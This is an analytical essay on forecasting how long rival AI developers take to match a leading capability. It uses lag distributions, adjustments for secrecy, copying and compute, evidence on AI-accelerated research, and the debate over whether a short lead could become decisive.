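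Influence could also have run from OpenAI to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had started earlier but finished their November proof knowing that OpenAI had proved the forced version. If their unpublished work contained a proof of that version before 8 September, they were first. Publication dates can't show whether it did, and both sides have a stake in the answer.

Under the rule for recording doubtful cases, the entry would list a 73-day gap by publication for blowup with a force allowed, an unknown gap by working result, and disputed independence. The case does not show that Anthropic was ten weeks behind OpenAI, because the September proof came from thousands of agents running for less than four days, while the November proof came from two mathematicians working with AI on a harder version of the problem.

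## Estimating the lag behind a leading AI developer

The lags measured so far range from a day to more than a year, depending on who the rival was, what it had to match, and how long each company kept its model private. A forecaster has to state an assumption about each of these, and allow for lags longer than any in the short AI record.

1. Define the capability and the event to date. "Human-level AI" is too vague, but a forecaster can date the day a system first completes half of a fixed set of month-long software projects without help. Decide whether the rival must release such a system or only have it working internally, and whether any rival counts or only a named one. If three rivals work independently and each has a median lag of six months, the median wait for the first of them is only two months.
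2. Choose the comparison group before looking at its lags, and include leaders that nobody matched.
3. Start from recent AI lags. The quickest American rival has typically matched a leading public model in about two months, and Chinese developers have taken about four to eight.
4. Widen the estimate using the historical tail, because a few years of AI data cannot contain a ten-year lag.
5. Adjust for secrecy, copying and compute, but only where they have changed since the comparison cases. Recent lags already reflect the copying and chip shortages of their time.
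6. State the chance of a match by each of several dates, including the chance that nobody has caught up after five years.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has such a software system running internally, and the first three steps give a median lag of six months. This number is only an illustration. It is longer than the usual lag between American companies, as it might be for a difficult skill that the leader has not released. With a constant arrival rate, the chance that a rival arrives within $t$ months is

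$$P(T\le t)=1-2^{-t/6}.$$

This gives an 11% chance within one month, 29% within three and 75% within twelve.

A constant rate fitted the 1922 list badly because it produced far too few long gaps. A simple formula with a longer tail is

$$P(T>t)=\frac{m}{m+t},$$

where $m$ is again the median. With a median of three years, it predicts that 23% of gaps exceed ten years and 6% exceed fifty. The shares in the list were 24% and 5%. The formula also has a natural interpretation. It is exactly what results if every case has a constant arrival rate but the rate differs between cases, following an exponential distribution with an average of $1/m$. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the rivals are close or hopelessly far behind is in much the same position.

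| Time since the leader succeeded | Chance of a match, constant rate | Chance of a match, longer tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 14% |
| 3 months | 29% | 33% |
| 6 months | 50% | 50% |
| 12 months | 75% | 67% |
| 2 years | 94% | 80% |
| 5 years | 99.9% | 91% |

The two columns barely differ in the first six months, so a forecaster could not tell from a few recent lags which distribution is right. But the chance that the leader is still alone after two years is 6% under one distribution and 20% under the other, and after five years it is 0.1% and about 9%. For someone worried about one company having sole use of a powerful system for years, the choice of distribution matters more than whether the median is five months or seven.

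If no rival has matched the leader after a year, the constant rate still gives a median wait of six more months. The longer-tailed formula gives eighteen, because under that formula a year without a match is evidence that the rivals were not close.

The tail's shape comes from independent discoveries in earlier centuries, which are a weak basis for forecasting companies that watch each other daily. The formula also predicts too few ties. It implies that 14% of the gaps in the 1922 list would fall within the same calendar year, but 37% did, so it may understate the chance of a rival matching the leader within days or weeks.

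### Adjusting for secrecy, copying and compute

If the leader hides its success for six months and rivals work at half their usual rate until they hear of it, the median lag under the constant-rate model rises from six months to nine. The chance that a rival matches the leader within three months falls from 29% to 16%, and the chance within a year falls from 75% to 65%.

If the comparison cases are dated by release, they also need correcting for the time each company kept its model private.

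Copying can increase or decrease. If half of the followers' arrival rate came from hiring the leader's staff and training on its outputs, and the leader stopped both, the median lag would double to twelve months. Theft mainly affects the chance of a match in the first weeks. A 10% chance that a rival steals the model within a month raises the chance of a match in that month from 11% to 20%, but raises the chance within a year only from 75% to 78%.

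A useful measure of compute is effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put its growth in AI development at roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a rival that loses half its training compute falls behind by $\log_{10}2=0.30$ years, or 3.6 months. Export controls that had this effect would raise a median lag of six months to nearly ten. This assumes that the rival can't make up the loss with better methods, so it is probably an upper estimate for a modest shortage. It could be too low for a severe shortage, because the rival would also have less compute for experiments.

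These adjustments are numerical guesses, but stating each one separately lets a critic dispute the halved arrival rate, for example, without rejecting the whole forecast.

### Converting time into capability

Six months behind a slow leader is a much smaller disadvantage than six months behind a fast one. Let the leader advance at $a$ times the old pace and the follower at $b$ times, and suppose that the leader passed the follower's present level $\ell$ months ago. The leader is then ahead by $a\ell$ months of progress at the old pace, and the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level is

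$$\frac{a\ell}{b}.$$

If the leader moves twice as fast as before, a six-month lead equals 12 months of progress at the old pace. A follower still at the old pace needs 12 months to reach the leader's current position. In that time the leader advances another 24 months' worth at the old pace, which the follower needs 24 more months to match. The lag keeps doubling this way until the follower speeds up or copies the leader.

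The next table applies this to other paces for the leader, while the follower stays at the old pace. The last column assumes that effective compute grew tenfold a year at the old pace.

| Leader's pace | Value of a one-month lead, at the old pace | Value of a six-month lead, at the old pace | Six-month lead in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 month | 6 months | 3 times |
| 1.3 times | 1.3 months | 7.8 months | 4.5 times |
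| 2 times | 2 months | 12 months | 10 times |
| 3 times | 3 months | 18 months | 32 times |
| 10 times | 10 months | 5 years | 100,000 times |

This arithmetic assumes the leader moved at the higher pace for the whole of its lead. If it has only just sped up, its six-month lead still equals six months of progress at the old pace, though the lead will grow.

The follower may also speed up. If the leader's research accelerates because of AI, a follower should get the same help once its own models are as good, and could then repeat the leader's path six months later. The lag would stay at six months, but the lead in capability would still double, because each month would bring twice as much progress. Public lags could therefore look stable while the leader's advantage grew.

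### How fast two of the leaders are moving

The best evidence on pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their developers. Its staff studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on released and unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

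The public basis for the estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the measured speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a six-month lead equals 6.6 to 17.4 months of progress at the old pace.

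The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make part of the apparent speed-up an error. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The first possibility matters more for a lag estimate, because it would lower the estimate of the leader's pace and so the value of its lead.

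Much of the speed-up can't be seen from outside. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump and otherwise kept to its earlier pace, but the unreleased models rule that out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models Anthropic had by 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

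By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Then, on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

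These two statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true. AI could be doing a large share of the work while total progress stays on its old trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed. The lab may also have sped up since it collected the data for its October report. A measured index is stronger evidence than an interview, so the report's finding deserves more weight for the period it covers.

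A follower can draw level with at least one leader without any measured speed-up from AI, if it is willing and able to spend more. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a combined index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above that class. Decrypt reports that Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. So even if Anthropic is moving at twice the old pace and Google at the old pace, Google will not necessarily fall further and further behind.

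### Could a lead of weeks be enough?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against expecting a sudden, lasting lead. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse but still very useful. Progress would then be continuous, and the first company to reach any level would have rivals with systems nearly as good. The short lags between American companies since 2024 fit this view.

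In the chapter of *Superintelligence* that contains his table of races, Nick Bostrom argued that such lags might still be long enough to give the first project what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second began. If the same change took many years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

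These views disagree more about how long the change would take than about the lag. With a constant rate and a median lag of six months, the chance that the leader finishes the change before any rival reaches the starting point is 89% if the change takes one month, 25% if it takes a year and 6% if it takes two years. With the longer tail, the chances are 86%, 33% and 20%. Bostrom's conclusion is therefore reasonable if the change takes weeks, but mostly fails if it takes years.

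It is harder to judge whether progress could be fast enough to make a lead of weeks decisive. If a decisive lead means being five years ahead at the old pace, a developer with a four-week lead would have to advance 65 times as fast as before, more than thirty times the speed-up METR estimated. At METR's estimate, four weeks are worth eight weeks of progress at the old pace, which is about the lag that the quickest American rivals have usually closed. By this standard, a lead of weeks would not be decisive today.

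Davidson and Houlden modeled what might happen once AI can do all the work of AI research. They gave a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would be compressed into less than one. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and a four-week lead would equal about nine months. Even this fast case therefore fits a decisive lead of months better than one of weeks, although a lead of weeks could be decisive if the pace were much higher for part of that year.

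Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, made one of the strongest recent arguments that progress could reach such speeds. She reasoned backwards from METR's estimate. Training compute supplies part of all progress, so if compute keeps growing as before, researchers must improve their methods more than twice as fast to double the total. If compute supplied a share $c$ of earlier progress, the required speed-up in methods is

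$$s=\frac{2-c}{1-c}.$$

A share between a third and a half gives Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She then widened it to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. Making that progress two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much labor. Because further improvements get harder to find, Cotra put the present labor multiple at around ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally reported. If AI help on this scale improves the next models, and those models help even more, progress could keep accelerating. In her naive extrapolation, superintelligence arrived within a year.

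The same square root limits the leader's advantage from better AI helpers. If a follower has as much compute for experiments as the leader but its AI adds half as much labor, the follower improves its methods at $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%, of the leader's pace. That is a real handicap, but copying could offset it.

Some evidence also suggests that full automation has not arrived. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent AI models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published in a paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This test covers only one technique, and AI can speed up research a great deal without inventing anything comparable by itself. But the result is a reason not to assume that Davidson and Houlden's starting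 condition already holds.

Published scenarios depend on similar assumptions. *AI 2027* follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI to speed up AI research while its rivals are 3–9 months behind. Under the six-month example, any one rival has a 35% chance of falling in that range with a constant rate, or 27% with the longer tail. The range is a sensible central case, but under these assumptions it doesn't cover most of the possibilities.

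In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the leading companies are a year or two ahead of the best open-source AI, and the explosion in capability also takes a year or two, so open systems would reach the starting point only around the time the explosion ended. Epoch AI's measurements weaken this argument, because they put open-weight models about four to seven months behind in 2026. With a six-month lag and a one-year explosion, open-weight developers would start halfway through. The argument holds only if leaders stop releasing their best models, so that public lags no longer reflect the real ones, or if followers lack the compute to use what they have.

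A lead can also last without a sudden explosion. RAND, an American policy research organization, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that sustains itself because better AI brings in more money and use, which help the leader build still better AI. Followers would then fall further behind until ordinary competition and policy could no longer close the gap.

A small model makes the condition clearer. Let $D$ be the leader's advantage in months of old progress, and let followers copy a fraction $c$ of it each month. If the two paces stay constant, the advantage changes at the rate

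$$\frac{dD}{dt}=(a-b)-cD,$$

and settles at $(a-b)/c$. With the leader at twice the old pace, the follower at the old pace, and 10% copied each month, it settles at ten months of old progress, which is a lag of five months. But suppose that a larger advantage makes the leader faster, so that $a-b=gD$. The advantage then grows without limit if $g$ is greater than $c$, and shrinks away if it is smaller.

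People who expect a lasting lead must assume that this feedback outweighs the leaks, while those who expect rivals to stay close must assume that the leaks will continue even when the leader has every reason to stop them. Nobody has measured the rate of the feedback or the leaks. The changes at the top since GPT-4 suggest that leaks and rivals' own efforts have outweighed the feedback so far, but those changes happened when AI did far less of the research.

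Even a long sole lead can end. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months before the Soviet Union built its own. To keep its position, a leader has to use its lead to hold others back or keep advancing faster than they do.

### How such estimates go wrong

Some estimates use only famous near-ties. If a forecaster's examples are the telephone, the two Olympiad medals and the VP ≠ VNP proofs, the median lag is about a day. Such a sample is recognizable because every leader in it has a follower and no lag is long. A better sample starts from a list of leads, including those, like GPT-5.4 Pro's, that no rival had matched when the data ended.

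The lag between releases can also differ from the lag between finished models. Suppose the real lag stays at six months, but the leader starts keeping its models private for four months instead of one, while the follower still waits one. The lag between releases falls from six months to three, and the follower seems to be catching up. Forecasters should suspect a longer private period when public lags shrink just as leaders report stronger unreleased models.

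An estimate that counts copies as independent discoveries will badly understate how long rivals would need alone. The followers' timing can reveal this error. If they were working independently, some should succeed before the leader announces or releases anything, as some structural biologists did. If nearly all succeed soon afterwards, news or copying is probably responsible. A forecaster can check this by recalculating the median lag without the doubtful cases. If it rises from six months to three years, for example, the short lag depended on access to the leader's work and would not last without it.

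The last mistake is to assume that lags will stay the same when secrecy or compute changes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If other leaders become equally guarded, estimates based on years when they published more will be too short. New export controls, a crackdown on training with rivals' outputs, or a follower's giant new data center could also make past estimates outdated.

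A forecaster can detect this kind of change by recording whether rivals match each leading capability within a year. With a six-month median and a constant rate, each capability has a 25% chance of going unmatched that long. Two in a row would go unmatched about 6% of the time, which is weak evidence of a change, but four in a row would do so only 0.4% of the time. With the longer tail, these chances rise to 11% and about 1%. All these figures assume that the cases are independent, but they usually aren't, because one struggling rival can fail to match several capabilities for the same reason. The leader may also have been far ahead for most of the time it takes to observe four misses, so a forecaster should adjust the estimate for a known change in secrecy or compute without waiting for them.
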